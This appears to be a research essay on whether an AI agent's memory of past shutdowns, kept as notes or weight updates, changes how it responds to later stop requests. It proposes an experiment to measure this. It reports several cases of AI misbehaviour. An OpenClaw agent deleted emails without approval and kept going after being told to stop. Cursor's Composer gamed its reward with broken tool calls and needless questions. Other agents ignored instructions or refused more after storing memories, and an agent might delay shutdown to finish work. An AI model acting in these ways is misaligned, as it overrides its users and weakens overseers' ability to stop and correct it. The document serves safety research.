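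A Reflexion-style routine could produce the lesson about status reports if it counted the stop as a failure. The agent posted a report just before the stop, so the report looks like the mistake. A session that follows this lesson will work silently until all forty batches are done. The engineer no longer gets the report that would have prompted her to stop the session, so the session has no instruction to refuse, and ShutdownMod would miss the problem. If she interrupts anyway, the session may obey at once, or it may treat "finish the migration" as the more important instruction. The note doesn't mention stopping, so a reviewer could easily take it for a harmless preference about communication.

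The rule about stops is the only one of the three that covers the situation directly. It will probably make the agent easier to interrupt, given how much clear instructions helped in Google DeepMind's tests. But "save state" is ambiguous. It could mean writing down a batch number, which takes a second. However, a model might decide that the state isn't safe to save until the current batch has finished, and the rule would then give it a reason to delay. The rule also doesn't specify who can order a stop, which matters if an attacker can plant a fake request in a file.

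Only experiments can show whether, and how often, models behave in these ways. But the example shows that knowing an agent remembers being stopped isn't enough to predict what it will do. The usual ways of tidying a memory store also favour general advice over a bare record of the stop.

### Notes that reach other agents

So far, the agent reading the note has been a continuation of the one that was stopped, but a different agent can also read it. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memory stores that several agents can work on at the same time. Anthropic keeps each store synchronised across the sessions that share it, and a session can have up to eight stores attached. If the migration agent shares a store with a billing agent, a lesson about status reports could reach the billing agent even though nobody has ever stopped it.

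Other products share less. The subagents that a Claude Code session launches to help with a task don't usually load its automatic notes. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites subagents reading the same CLAUDE.md file as an early example of sharing, though that file mainly contains instructions written by people. Agents may also find ways to communicate that nobody set up for them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged notes on a message board.

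In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, Alex Mallen considers which values are most likely to spread through a model's long-term memory. By memetic spread he means that a disposition which is rare at first becomes more common or more powerful through that memory. He argues that an instance with long-term goals has a reason to influence later instances, because those that share its values can help achieve its goals, while an instance that cares only about its present task has no particular reason to do so. The values most likely to be passed on are therefore those that aim at influence over later instances, and Mallen thinks many values of that kind are dangerous.

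An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose operators stop 1,000 sessions. In ten of them, the model has come to care a great deal about its successors finishing the work, and in half of those ten it leaves a note urging them to. In the other 990, the model doesn't care, but about one session in a hundred leaves a note about stops anyway. The store now has about fifteen notes about stops, and a third of them come from 1 per cent of the sessions. If later sessions take up the attitude and write similar notes, that share grows.

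The argument depends on its first step, that some sessions have such a motive. Mallen calls the risk speculative and says there are no clear examples of it yet. The argument also applies to any values that aim at influence, and some of these are benign. A model that wanted its successors to remain easy to stop would have just as good a reason to write "on a stop, save state and exit".

A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argues that, as long as the weights stay fixed, it is very hard to find any text that would turn a well-behaved model into one that schemes against its developers. The commenter adds that selection among notes puts weaker pressure on a model than reinforcement learning does, so a model that finished training without such tendencies is unlikely to pick them up from a file. The commenter expects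 sloppy work and cheating on tasks to spread first.

Mallen replies that a training episode leaves almost nothing behind in the world, whereas a deployed agent's project goes on, and later instances can help or damage it. It is therefore much more natural for a deployed agent to think about later instances. The commenter accepts this but still doubts that text alone would pass the scheming on to later instances.

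The commenter's objection is weaker for shutdown than for scheming. A note to finish before reporting can spread because it looks like useful advice, without corrupting anyone's values, and an agent can follow it just to do the job well. This is closer to the sloppy work the commenter expects than to scheming.

### Why readable notes are not always easy to check

The usual reply to these concerns is that people can read the notes and delete the bad ones. This is a good reply, and Anthropic's products support it. Claude Code stores its notes as plain text that users can open, edit or remove. Managed Agents records every change to a memory store and the session that made it, and developers can restore an earlier version. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that a filter can examine what the agent has kept as well as what it has seen. Overall, the paper considers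 learning stored in text much less worrying than learning that nobody can inspect.

But a reader can check only what the notes still contain. Letta, which favours written memory, says that summaries can drop important detail without warning. After two rounds of merging, the record of the stop at 14:10 may be reduced to "finish the migration before reporting status". A reviewer would need the transcript to see where that instruction came from, and Claude Code deletes old transcripts after a set period but keeps the notes. In Managed Agents, Anthropic promises to keep older versions of a note for only 30 days, though it keeps the most recent ones for longer.

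Some stores may also be too large for a person to review. Anthropic's documentation for Managed Agents gives a limit of 2,000 notes per store and about 25,000 tokens per note. A full store would therefore hold about 50 million tokens, which would take one person something like a working year to read. Few stores will come near that size, and a programmer can read a 200-line index in a few minutes. But if many agents write to a store all day, software would have to do most of the reading. A search for words like "stop" and "shutdown" would find two of the three notes from the migration and miss the one about status reports.

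A developer could have a model read the notes instead. Shinn and colleagues suggested in 2023 that monitoring an agent's reflections might reveal its intentions before it acted. In a post, Redwood Research lists a similar check among its countermeasures, but warns that a model which agrees with a note may not report it. It also suggests giving a monitoring copy of the model no access to the store, so that the notes can't influence it, but that copy may then lack the context to recognise a bad action.

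All of these checks are harder when the agent writes its own notes. A person who writes instructions for an agent knows what they are for. If anyone reviews the agent's notes, they do so afterwards and see a short piece of sensible-sounding advice. They can easily delete it, but they first have to realise that it came from a shutdown and that the agent drew the wrong conclusion.

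## The view that weight updates are the serious channel

Some researchers accept that notes can affect behaviour but worry much more about changes to the weights. A person who finds a bad note can delete it and get back the model they had before. A change to the weights is harder to find and undo, and it affects everyone who uses the updated model.

### Deleting a document and altering a model

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) makes the case with a hypothetical coding assistant called CodeBot. Today, a developer would train CodeBot, freeze its weights, test it and release it. If CodeBot learned continually, its weights would change whenever users accepted, rejected or corrected its suggestions, and after six months people would be using a model that nobody had tested.

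If CodeBot misbehaves because of a document it has looked up, the developer can delete the document, but if the cause is a pattern in the weights, someone has to alter the weights, and the post argues that nobody knows how to do this reliably. The weights also hold the model's safety training, and nothing protects it from later updates. Suppose users often object when CodeBot refuses a request, and most of them have a legitimate purpose. A model that learns from user satisfaction could gradually refuse less, even if nobody attacks it.

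Something similar could happen with shutdown. Users might often type "stop", look over the agent's work and then tell it to carry on. A model trained on many such sessions could learn that "stop" is rarely final and start treating it as a suggestion. It would have learned this from the sessions together, so there would be no single sentence for a reviewer to find and remove.

The contrast with notes is a little too strong, because a developer can restore an earlier checkpoint, which removes everything the model has learned since. But that also removes the useful learning, and someone has to work out which checkpoint was the last good one. With notes, a developer can work on single entries. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) tests individual entries in an agent's memory by freezing the memory and running later tasks twice, once with the full memory and once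 with one entry removed. For weights, the nearest equivalent is to train a second model without the sessions in question.

### Bounded and unbounded updates

In *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of posts, Subramani and Arike distinguish kinds of learning by how far they can change an agent and whether people can read the result, as well as by where the agent stores it. The third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, calls updates unbounded if they let an agent drift arbitrarily far from the checkpoint its developer tested. Updates are legible if people can read what the agent has learned, and inscrutable if they can't. Both distinctions are matters of degree.

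Notes in a text file are usually legible, and a developer can remove them if the agent's behaviour changes. Repeated weight updates are usually inscrutable, and there may be no limit to how far they can change the model. However, legibility and control don't depend only on whether the memory is in the weights. The second post in the series describes a method called Cartridges, which stores documents outside the weights as numbers the model uses internally, so a person can't read them like a note. A developer could also limit how far weight updates can move a model. The fourth post, *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, identifies two properties as especially important for risk: whether people can interpret the memory, and whether they keep enough control to do things like roll back an update.

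The series also argues that developers lose control over what a model learns from. Before release, they can choose the training tasks and remove any that reward bad behaviour, but after release the model learns from whatever tasks users bring. The third post compares this to how people rewarded for billable hours can become less honest about how they spend their time.

Training on one thing can also change something that seems unrelated. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues cite a model that mentioned goblins more often after its developer rewarded a "Nerdy" conversational personality. They also cite experiments in which training on a narrow kind of misbehaviour made models misbehave much more broadly. So a developer can't assume that an update leaves a model's response to shutdown unchanged just because the training data is about something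 else.

Given these risks, developers might prefer to keep everything in text. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context. But according to the second post in the series, some kinds of learning probably need weight updates, because models handle large amounts of interrelated new material badly when it is only in their context. According to the same post, developers haven't widely adopted simple ways of updating weights in frontier systems because these often damage existing skills.

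The evidence that notes matter little is weaker than the evidence that weight updates are hard to control. In the experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues, putting earlier attempts into the context produced most of the improvement, and weight updates added little. Text can also be riskier in one respect, because, as the third post points out, an agent could copy its files, including everything it had learned, far more easily than it could steal its own weights. The view is therefore stronger as a claim that a bad weight update would be hard to detect and reverse than as a claim that weight updates change behaviour more than notes do.

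### Test-time training, step by step

"Weight updates" covers two very different processes, and test-time training is the less worrying of them. Most language models are transformers, which combine attention layers with MLP layers. Attention looks back over earlier tokens, while the MLP layers process each token separately and hold much of the model's general knowledge. The method that Tandon and colleagues developed works like this:

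1. The model reads a batch of about 1,000 tokens and predicts each one from those before it.
2. The software computes the loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.
3. It takes one step that reduces this loss, W_new = W_old − η∇ℓ(W_old), where W is the adjustable weights, ℓ is the loss and η sets the size of the step.
4. The model reads the next batch with the new weights.

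Only MLP layers in the last quarter of the network change. Each block that changes also has a second MLP layer that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pretraining. The attention layers also stay fixed and attend to the most recent 8,000 tokens.

The model also trains on its own output once it has written enough to fill a batch, so if an agent writes "I'll finish this before stopping", that sentence can become training text. But an unfinished batch produces no update, so if an operator's request arrives in the middle of a batch and the session ends at once, the request never affects the weights.

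A newer method can add test-time training to an existing model without redesigning it. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, change only the last of the three weight matrices in an MLP layer. The model processes a chunk of text with the current matrix, and the software then updates the matrix before the next chunk:

W_new = W_old + ηV̂ᵀZ

Z holds the layer's internal activity for each token in the chunk, and V̂ holds targets built from the tokens that follow. The researchers prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if token B followed token A earlier in the text, the update raises B's score when A reappears and barely changes the scores of other tokens. For example, if the migration log says "stopped by operator", the model becomes more likely to predict "operator" the next time it reads "stopped by". With some further training, the method improved the performance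 of a model with 4 billion weights on tasks with up to 128,000 tokens of context.

Researchers usually update only some of the weights because updating all of them takes a lot of computation. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) estimates that one update to all the weights over a context of 100,000 tokens takes as much computation as generating about 120,000 tokens. Its method changes only the query projections, the part of attention that determines what the model looks for in earlier text. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) writes information from the prompt into a small set of weights before the model starts to answer.

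The adjusted weights do not have to persist after the text that changed them. Tandon and colleagues left short documents out of their training data because packing several into one sequence would have required resetting the adjusted layers at each boundary, which slowed training. Feng and colleagues' method processes the first chunk with the original model's matrix, and *Select-TTT* (2026), a follow-up, describes the same starting point. Nothing from a stopped session remains in the weights unless an operator saves the adjusted matrix and reloads it for the next session.

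### Titans and Hope

Two designs from Google Research give this kind of memory a larger role. *Titans* (2025) adds a memory module to a model whose attention covers only a limited stretch of recent text. The module is a small network whose weights change as the model reads. It learns to produce a value when given a key, both computed from the input, and its loss is the error in recalling the value.

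The size of each change depends on what the researchers call surprise, which they measure by the gradient of that loss. Momentum lets a surprising passage keep affecting the updates for a while, and decay makes old associations fade. An unexpected message that an operator has stopped the job would probably cause a large update. If the module kept its weights, the tenth identical message would probably cause a smaller one. "Surprise" here means only that the module predicted badly, so a pleasant message and a disastrous one can be equally surprising.

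Samuel Knoche reports in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* that the largest Titans experiment used a model with 760 million weights, which is small by current standards. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an attempt to rebuild the system, found the results hard to reproduce because the original paper came without code and left several design choices unclear.

Nested Learning, by the same researchers, addresses a gap in how ordinary transformers retain information. Attention adapts to every new token but keeps nothing once the context is gone, while the MLP layers keep what they learned in training but never change afterwards. Its prototype, Hope, fills this gap with a chain of MLP blocks that update at different rates. Fast blocks update after short stretches of text, while slow ones update less often and hold more stable patterns.

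In one experiment, according to Knoche, a pretrained model fitted with these blocks had to learn two languages with few speakers, Manchu and then Kalamang, from text in its context. An ordinary model lost much of its Manchu when it learned Kalamang. A version with three levels of memory scored close to what it would have with one language alone.

In a system like this, the slow blocks could retain a pattern across many shutdowns after the details of each one are lost, but only if someone keeps the updated weights between sessions. Knoche notes that doing this separately for each user would be costly, since providers save money by serving many people from one shared set of weights. Trust is another problem. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, told IBM's own publication that people rely on static weights because a model that worked yesterday should work today, whereas one that keeps learning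 could behave differently for different users.

### Why prediction is different from reward

All these methods store information about the text a model reads, and none of them rewards or punishes the model for what happened. The difference shows in the update rules. When a model learns to predict text x in context c, its weights move in the direction

∇ log p(x | c)

which makes the text that occurred more likely. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the weights move in the direction

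A ∇ log π(a | c)

where a is the model's action and A is how much better or worse the result was than expected. If A is positive, the action becomes more likely, and if A is negative, it becomes less likely.

Suppose the migration agent obeys a stop and loses half a batch of work. If the lost work makes the advantage A negative, reinforcement learning makes obeying less likely next time. Test-time training on the log instead makes the model better at predicting words like "stopped at batch 21", and it would do the same if the stop had gone perfectly. Raising the probability of the next word from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the prediction loss for that word from 2.3 to 1.2, whatever the word means.

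Training on a prediction loss can still affect how a language model acts, because the model acts by producing text, and learning to predict a certain kind of behaviour can make the model more likely to produce it. Tice and colleagues changed how models behaved by changing the text about AI that they learned to predict. If a log describes many agents that put off stopping, test-time training on it might lead the model to imitate them. But whether the training encouraged or discouraged delay would depend on what the log describes, not on how much the stop harmed the agent. A few lines would probably also have little effect, since models in the experiment by Song and colleagues couldn't recall facts after one small update.

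### How Cursor's learning loop works

A learning loop can use rewards and keep the result, so it is much closer to what people who hold this view fear. In the Composer loop, which Cursor described in March 2026, the reward comes from real users. Jackson and colleagues explain that Cursor mainly trains its coding models in simulated environments, which imitate a computer well but a user badly. Learning from actual use avoids simulating the user.

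In each five-hour cycle, Cursor turns billions of tokens from people's interactions with the current checkpoint into rewards for the next update. It then tests the new checkpoint, partly on its own CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. Speed matters because the training data should come from the version of the model being trained, or one very close to it. Training on older data is more likely to reinforce a behaviour past the point where it helps.

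Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different groups of users. The model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell 10.3 per cent. These are the company's own figures, without margins of error, but they suggest that the loop can measurably change a product's behaviour in ordinary use.

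Whether Composer's frequent updates count as continual learning depends on the definition. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative treats collecting feedback, then training, testing and releasing a new version, as existing practice. Pacchiardi and colleagues also exclude new releases by AI providers from their definition. The second post of *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, by contrast, gives Composer as an example of learning through weight updates. Each checkpoint is frozen while people use it, so the updates are formally a series of ordinary releases. But at one release every five hours, a programmer could use more than thirty versions in a week. Cursor's Tab model, which suggests code as people type, has had even shorter cycles, of 1.5 to 2 hours, according to *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed reinforcement learning systems should keep learning.

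### Two ways Composer exploited its rewards

Composer twice learned behaviour that Cursor didn't want, because of how the loop scored its work. In the clearer case, described earlier, it learned to issue broken tool calls (the commands a model uses to read a file or run a program) on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor discarded any example containing a broken call instead of penalising it.

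Broken calls could become more likely without being rewarded directly. When a proper attempt failed, the penalty made similar attempts less likely. The probabilities of all possible replies add up to one, so other replies, including broken calls, became more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data and scoring them as bad.

The other case was harder to recognise because asking clarifying questions is often good, and Cursor wants Composer to do it when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward came from its code edits, and it learned to put off risky ones by asking the user questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The reward function never made asking too many questions worse than editing, so the rate of editing would have dropped sharply without a correction. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function.

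Both exploits show that a released model can learn from a gap in the scoring to avoid a bad score without doing the work. Neither involved a shutdown, and neither is evidence about how Composer responds to one.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make this kind of cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas people trying to get work done will complain. This is a good argument when the cheating annoys users, as broken commands and endless questions do. It is weaker for shutdown, because a user may never notice that an agent has become slower to stop, or may even be pleased that it finished the job.

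### What tests before release would have to include

The best objection to this view is that each checkpoint must pass tests before anyone uses it. CodeBot changes during use, but Cursor can reject a bad version of Composer before release. The tests are a safeguard, but only for the behaviour they measure. Jackson and colleagues describe checks for significant regressions but don't mention shutdown. A checkpoint that writes better code but stops less reliably when told to could easily pass a coding test.

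Adding a few stop requests to the tests would help but wouldn't be enough to catch carry-over. A test that begins with an empty context might miss a habit that appears only in situations like those in the training data. So the tests would need long tasks that an operator pauses, stops or rolls back, followed by sessions in which the agent has records of those events. They would also need to measure what the agent does before a request arrives, such as whether it still reports its progress.

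Pacchiardi and colleagues propose something similar for continual learning in general. They would put a system through many sessions in a controlled environment, pausing its learning at regular intervals to test its abilities and tendencies. Fazl Barez, one of the co-authors, also wrote the Oxford post, so the proposal and the post shouldn't count as independent support for the same worry.

Even a clear rise in resistance wouldn't prove that past shutdowns caused it, because each update also contains thousands of ordinary sessions. To find the cause, a developer could train a second model with the interrupted sessions replaced by an equal amount of other sessions, then compare the two models. Doing this every five hours would be expensive, but the developer could do it occasionally.

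A series of updates can add up to an unbounded change even if each one seems bounded, and a developer can catch this drift only by comparing each new version with a fixed older one as well as with the previous one. Suppose a model fails to comply with 2 per cent of stop requests, and each update adds 0.1 percentage points. With 1,000 trials per version, the uncertainty in the difference between two neighbouring versions is about 1.2 points either way, so every update would look harmless. With an update every five hours, the rate would reach 16.4 per cent after thirty days and 144 updates, though real changes would probably not all go in the same direction.

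The model could also learn from the shutdown tests themselves. The Oxford post warns that a model which keeps learning might learn to recognise the style of an evaluation and behave more cautiously there than in ordinary use. If transcripts of shutdown tests got into the training data, the model could learn to stop during tests without becoming any easier to stop in ordinary use. The developer would have to keep those transcripts out of the training data and make some tests look like normal sessions.

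Pacchiardi and colleagues add that good results from many simulated histories can't rule out a bad result from a history nobody tried, because small differences in early experience might lead to large differences later. They think this could happen with written memory too, since the notes an agent already has can influence which notes it retrieves. Both channels are therefore hard to test, although a bad note is much easier to remove once someone finds it.

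## Does a record of past shutdowns change later behaviour?

No one appears to have published an experiment that gives an AI agent a record of its own earlier shutdowns and then measures how it responds to the next one. Biyani et al. and Schlatter et al. tested agents that had no such record, and researchers who study memory rarely tell their agents to stop.

Two studies come fairly close to testing this. In *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), researchers interrupted web-browsing agents partway through a task to add to, change or withdraw part of the request. Even capable agents often kept relying on assumptions that the interruption had made outdated. But the study measured how each agent recovered within the same task, so it can't show whether one interruption affects how an agent responds to another in a later session.

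In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), an agent whose approach stops working can call a tool to roll back to an earlier state, giving a reason and keeping a lesson about what went wrong. The agent's instructions describe this as usually less work than patching a bad attempt. An operator's rollback is different because the agent doesn't request it and may not get an explanation.

The remaining evidence is about memory in general. It shows that agents act on what they have stored and gives some idea of how a shutdown record might change their behaviour.

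### Claims that agents save and reuse

The largest relevant experiment is the Personal Agent Sycophancy Benchmark (PASB), which Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*. Each of its 1,600 tasks has two chats. In the first, a user makes a doubtful claim, such as that throwing belongings away is never the right way to deal with clutter. The researchers then wipe the conversation and ask three neutral questions in the second chat, such as a request for a decluttering guide for clients. The claim can reach the second chat only through notes the agent chose to write during the first.

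Mao and colleagues ran the tasks on sixteen models, each in two agent frameworks, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. Another model judged whether the later answers relied on the claim. They did so 68.1 per cent of the time when the agent had saved it and 35.6 per cent when it hadn't. (The second figure is well above zero because a model can agree with a doubtful claim without any memory of the user.)

The agents decided what to save, so the tasks and models that produced notes may have differed from the rest in other ways. The gap of 32.5 percentage points shrinks to 28.4 within the same task, and to 25.3 within the same combination of model and framework. Both gaps are still large, but the researchers didn't assign the notes at random.

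They controlled saving more directly in a smaller test with one model, MiniMax-M3. Under Hermes-Agent, a strong instruction against saving the claim cut the share of runs with a saved claim from 22.8 to 14.2 per cent, and later reliance on the claim fell from 35.3 to 29.3 per cent. Having fewer notes can't explain the whole fall. Without the instruction, the model relied on the claim in 30.0 per cent of runs with no saved claim, which implies about 53 per cent of runs with one. Removing notes from 8.6 per cent of runs should therefore have lowered the overall rate by about two points, but it fell by six. The instruction may also have changed the wording of the notes, since those that remained less often presented the claim as settled.

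Another result suggests that the wording matters. When the user asked the agent over two turns to correct or delete the saved note, reliance fell to 29.9 per cent, although about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes.

This matters for shutdown because agents often record a claim with more authority than the user gave it, as happened in 38.8 per cent of PASB runs. If the engineer in the migration example restarts the agent and grumbles that it could have finished the batch first, the agent might record her remark as a rule that batches must finish. Her phrasing would also affect whether the agent saves the remark at all. OpenClaw saved the benchmark's claims in 7 per cent of runs when the user phrased them as personal opinions, and in 77 per cent when the user phrased them as procedures for future tasks.

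Newer models have only partly reduced the problem. In four model families, earlier generations relied on a saved claim 75.9 per cent of the time and an unsaved one 47.3 per cent. For the latest generation, those figures were 40.8 and 16.8 per cent. Both failure rates fell a lot, but the gap between them only narrowed from 28.6 percentage points to 24.

PASB tests answers to questions. *The Memory Trap* (2026) tests actions, and its results give some reason to doubt that agents are more careful when they act. The study compared fresh sessions with and without memories of harmless earlier interactions. The agents' own notes, which no attacker had tampered with, led them to take irreversible actions in simulated high-stakes tasks without asking the user, and even to skip safety checks. A memory from an ordinary conversation about something else can apparently make an agent harder to oversee.

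### Agents that copy their earlier runs

Some agents store whole runs instead of notes, and look up the most similar ones when given a new task. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested three such agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model. They found that the more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, an effect they call experience-following.

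The agents also copied mistakes. One agent, which wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, got 16.9 per cent of answers right with a fixed memory of 100 examples. Its accuracy fell to 13.0 per cent when it stored every run, but rose to 38.9 per cent when it stored only runs with correct answers. A driving agent showed the same pattern, but an agent that detected network attacks changed very little.

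If experience-following extends to shutdown, an agent would tend to repeat what it did in past shutdowns. It would be easier to stop if its memory held a run in which it halted at once, and more likely to delay if the stored run showed it finishing the batch first. The first few shutdowns could then matter more than later ones, because they would supply the examples the agent follows.

A filter that improves ordinary performance could make this worse. Suppose the migration software stores only runs that complete their task. It would discard a run in which the agent stopped when the engineer told it to, but keep one in which the agent ignored her and completed all forty batches. Later sessions would then find only examples of the agent ignoring her. Xiong and colleagues filtered runs by the quality of their output and didn't study interruptions, but any rule that treats only finished runs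 as good creates this risk.

Storing lessons from past runs isn't clearly safer than storing the whole runs. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compared the two approaches using three models on household, shopping and science tasks. Storing whole runs worked better in seven of the nine combinations of model and task, and storing lessons was ahead by about a point or less in the other two. ExpeL, an earlier method that stores lessons, raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's success rate on the household tasks from 70.4 to 88.0 per cent but cut Llama 4 Scout's from 29.3 to 7.2 per cent. A shutdown record might likewise help one model and harm another.

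Wang and colleagues also describe how a bad lesson could return after someone deletes it. If an agent followed the lesson before it was deleted and the software stored that run, a later summary of the run could produce the lesson again. In the migration, a reviewer might delete "finish the migration before reporting status" but keep the transcripts of successful sessions in which the agent worked silently. A model that summarises those transcripts could easily conclude that working silently is good practice. Wang and colleagues found associations between earlier and later lessons that fit this account, but the associations don't show that the old lessons caused the new ones.

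### The OpenClaw inbox

A case from February 2026 shows what an agent may record after a real shutdown. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. It began deleting emails without her approval. She twice told it to stop, in different words, and then ran to her computer to kill its processes, according to *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* (Tom's Hardware).

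The likely cause was compaction, in which the software shortens old context to make room for new text. Yue said that the size of her inbox triggered compaction and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process.

Afterwards she told the agent that she had been unable to stop it without killing everything. Hindustan Times reports in *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* that the agent replied that it had already saved a hard rule in its memory file: "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute". Text in that file survives compaction, so the rule could well prevent the agent from repeating its original mistake.

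But the agent had both acted without approval and kept going when she told it to stop, and the rule it quoted covers only the first mistake. A later session could read the file and still have no guidance on how to respond to a stop, even though the shutdown is the reason the rule exists. The case shows that an intervention can leave a lasting note, which completes the second and third steps towards carry-over. It provides no evidence about the last step, because neither report describes a later attempt to stop the agent.

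### Five possible effects

A record of past shutdowns could make an agent more likely to resist later ones. There is good evidence that memory can weaken related safety behaviour. After a coding agent in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) built up a memory of strategies from its own work, its refusal rate for harmful instructions fell by 45 per cent and the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) identifies records of carrying out tasks as a main cause of such declines, even when the tasks are harmless. A large store of advice on completing tasks might therefore affect an agent's response to a shutdown more than a single line about a past one.

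A record could also make resisting shutdown seem normal. *MemEvoBench* (2026) found that when memories portray risky behaviour as common or accepted, agents may treat it as normal. A log of sessions that each finished one more batch after a stop request might have this effect, even if nobody wrote it as advice.

An agent with many records of obeying stops could just as plausibly become too easy to stop, and halt whenever a file contains a fake request. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* found that stored examples of refusing made agents safer, but also made them refuse requests they should have accepted. If records of obeying stops have a similar effect, a fall in non-compliance would be only partly an improvement.

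An agent that has lost work might start saving its progress earlier. This would be the best outcome for the company running the migration, but none of these studies measured whether it happens. The change may also be hard to detect in products that give every agent an instruction to expect interruptions, as Anthropic's memory tool does, because the agent may already be saving often before its first shutdown.

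Alternatively, the agent might avoid whatever it thinks prompted the stop. *MemGuard* (2026) reports an audit of 200 lessons drawn from failed web tasks. Of these, 56 were overly broad warnings, 44 identified the wrong cause, and 28 were too specific. The researchers chose lessons that already looked risky, so these errors are probably less common in an ordinary memory store. The lesson "finish the migration before reporting status" would be this kind of error.

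Instructing a model to write a lesson can lead it to write a false one. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites a study in which models added safeguards against failures that had never happened when, among other conditions, their instructions presupposed failures. A prompt that reads "what went wrong?" after every shutdown also presupposes a failure, even if the engineer just needed the server for something else. The results in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) support keeping failed runs together with their source evidence, so that an agent can check what a lesson is based on before reusing it. That would help here only if the evidence included the engineer's reason for the shutdown.

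Finally, the record might not change later behaviour at all. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an agent that ran machine-learning experiments. Its instruction file included a warning that training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) causes overfitting, and an instruction not to test this again. The agent still tested it at least six times, and justified the repeats by claiming that the context was different. An agent could easily make a similar claim that a note about an earlier shutdown doesn't apply to the current one.

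Several of these effects could occur together. For example, an agent might save its work more often and obey every stop request, but report less so that it receives fewer of them.

### The missing experiment

The main part of the experiment would be a cheap extension of ShutdownMod, in which researchers vary a memory file at random:

| Condition | Text in the memory file |
|---|---|
| No record | None |
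| Unrelated record | "Logs rotated by server at 14:10, disk 60% full." |
| Neutral record | "Stopped by operator at 14:10, migration 60% done." |
| Task lesson | "Finish the migration before reporting status." |
| Compliance rule | "On a stop, save state and exit." |

The researchers would need to fit the wording to each session and pad the shorter records to make all four the same length. They would then compare each shutdown record with the unrelated one. Comparing the unrelated record with the empty file would show how much any extra text matters. All the records should go in the same place, because Schlatter and colleagues found that placement affects whether models obey an instruction.

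The researchers should also test every record with several kinds of stop request, since models comply with some more often than others. On SWE-chat, Biyani and colleagues recorded non-compliance rates of 2.7 per cent for a plain "stop now" and 0.3 per cent for a cancelled task. A record might affect the response to only one of these. For example, a note that work usually resumes after a stop could lead a model to delay when an operator says "stop now", but it has little bearing on a cancelled task.

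The number of trials depends on the size of the effect. For two conditions with non-compliance rates p₁ and p₂, a standard approximation gives the number needed in each as

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and the 0.84 to 80 per cent power (an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it exists). The overall rate on SWE-chat was 1.4 per cent. If a record doubled that to 2.8 per cent, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0410 / 0.000196, or about 1,640 independent trials per condition and 8,200 across five conditions. If the researchers tested all three shutdown records against the unrelated one and corrected for the extra comparisons by dividing the 5 per cent level by three, they would need about 2,190 trials per condition.

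The low starting rate is what makes the experiment large. Four of the seven models never failed to comply on SWE-chat, while Qwen 3.8 27B failed 18.2 per cent of the time on the plain stop request. Starting from that rate, far fewer trials would be enough:

| Starting non-compliance | Trials per condition to detect a doubling | Trials per condition to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 per cent (all models, all requests) | 1,640 | 3,320 |
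| 18.2 per cent (Qwen, plain stop request) | 90 | 220 |

A sensible first experiment would therefore use models and requests with a moderate failure rate, though its results would reveal little about models that almost always stop.

These figures assume that every trial is independent, which trials from the same session are not. Biyani and colleagues took 60 trials per model from each of only 50 SWE-chat sessions. With m trials per session and a correlation ρ between their results, the number needed grows by a factor of

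1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ were 0.05, this factor would be almost 4 with 60 trials per session, and each condition would need about 6,500 trials from nearly 110 sessions. Using the same sessions in every condition should reduce these numbers, because a session that makes a model slow to stop would probably do so whatever the memory file contains. But if records matter only in certain kinds of work, only adding sessions would help.

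Replaying old sessions can't show whether an agent saves its work sooner or avoids shutdown, because the agent sees the record of shutdowns only after the work in those sessions is done. To test for those effects, researchers would have to start the agent on a live task with the memory file already in place. They could then track how much unsaved work it has at each moment, how often it reports progress, and whether it tampers with the means of stopping it. Some tasks should run without a stop request, and others should contain fake stop requests, to catch an agent that has become too easy to stop.

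Records written by researchers also don't show what agents would write themselves. To find out, researchers could run a first session, shut it down, and let the software produce its usual notes. They would then choose at random whether to keep those notes for the next session or replace them with notes of equal length from an uninterrupted session. This would avoid the weakness in PASB, because chance would decide which sessions received the shutdown record.

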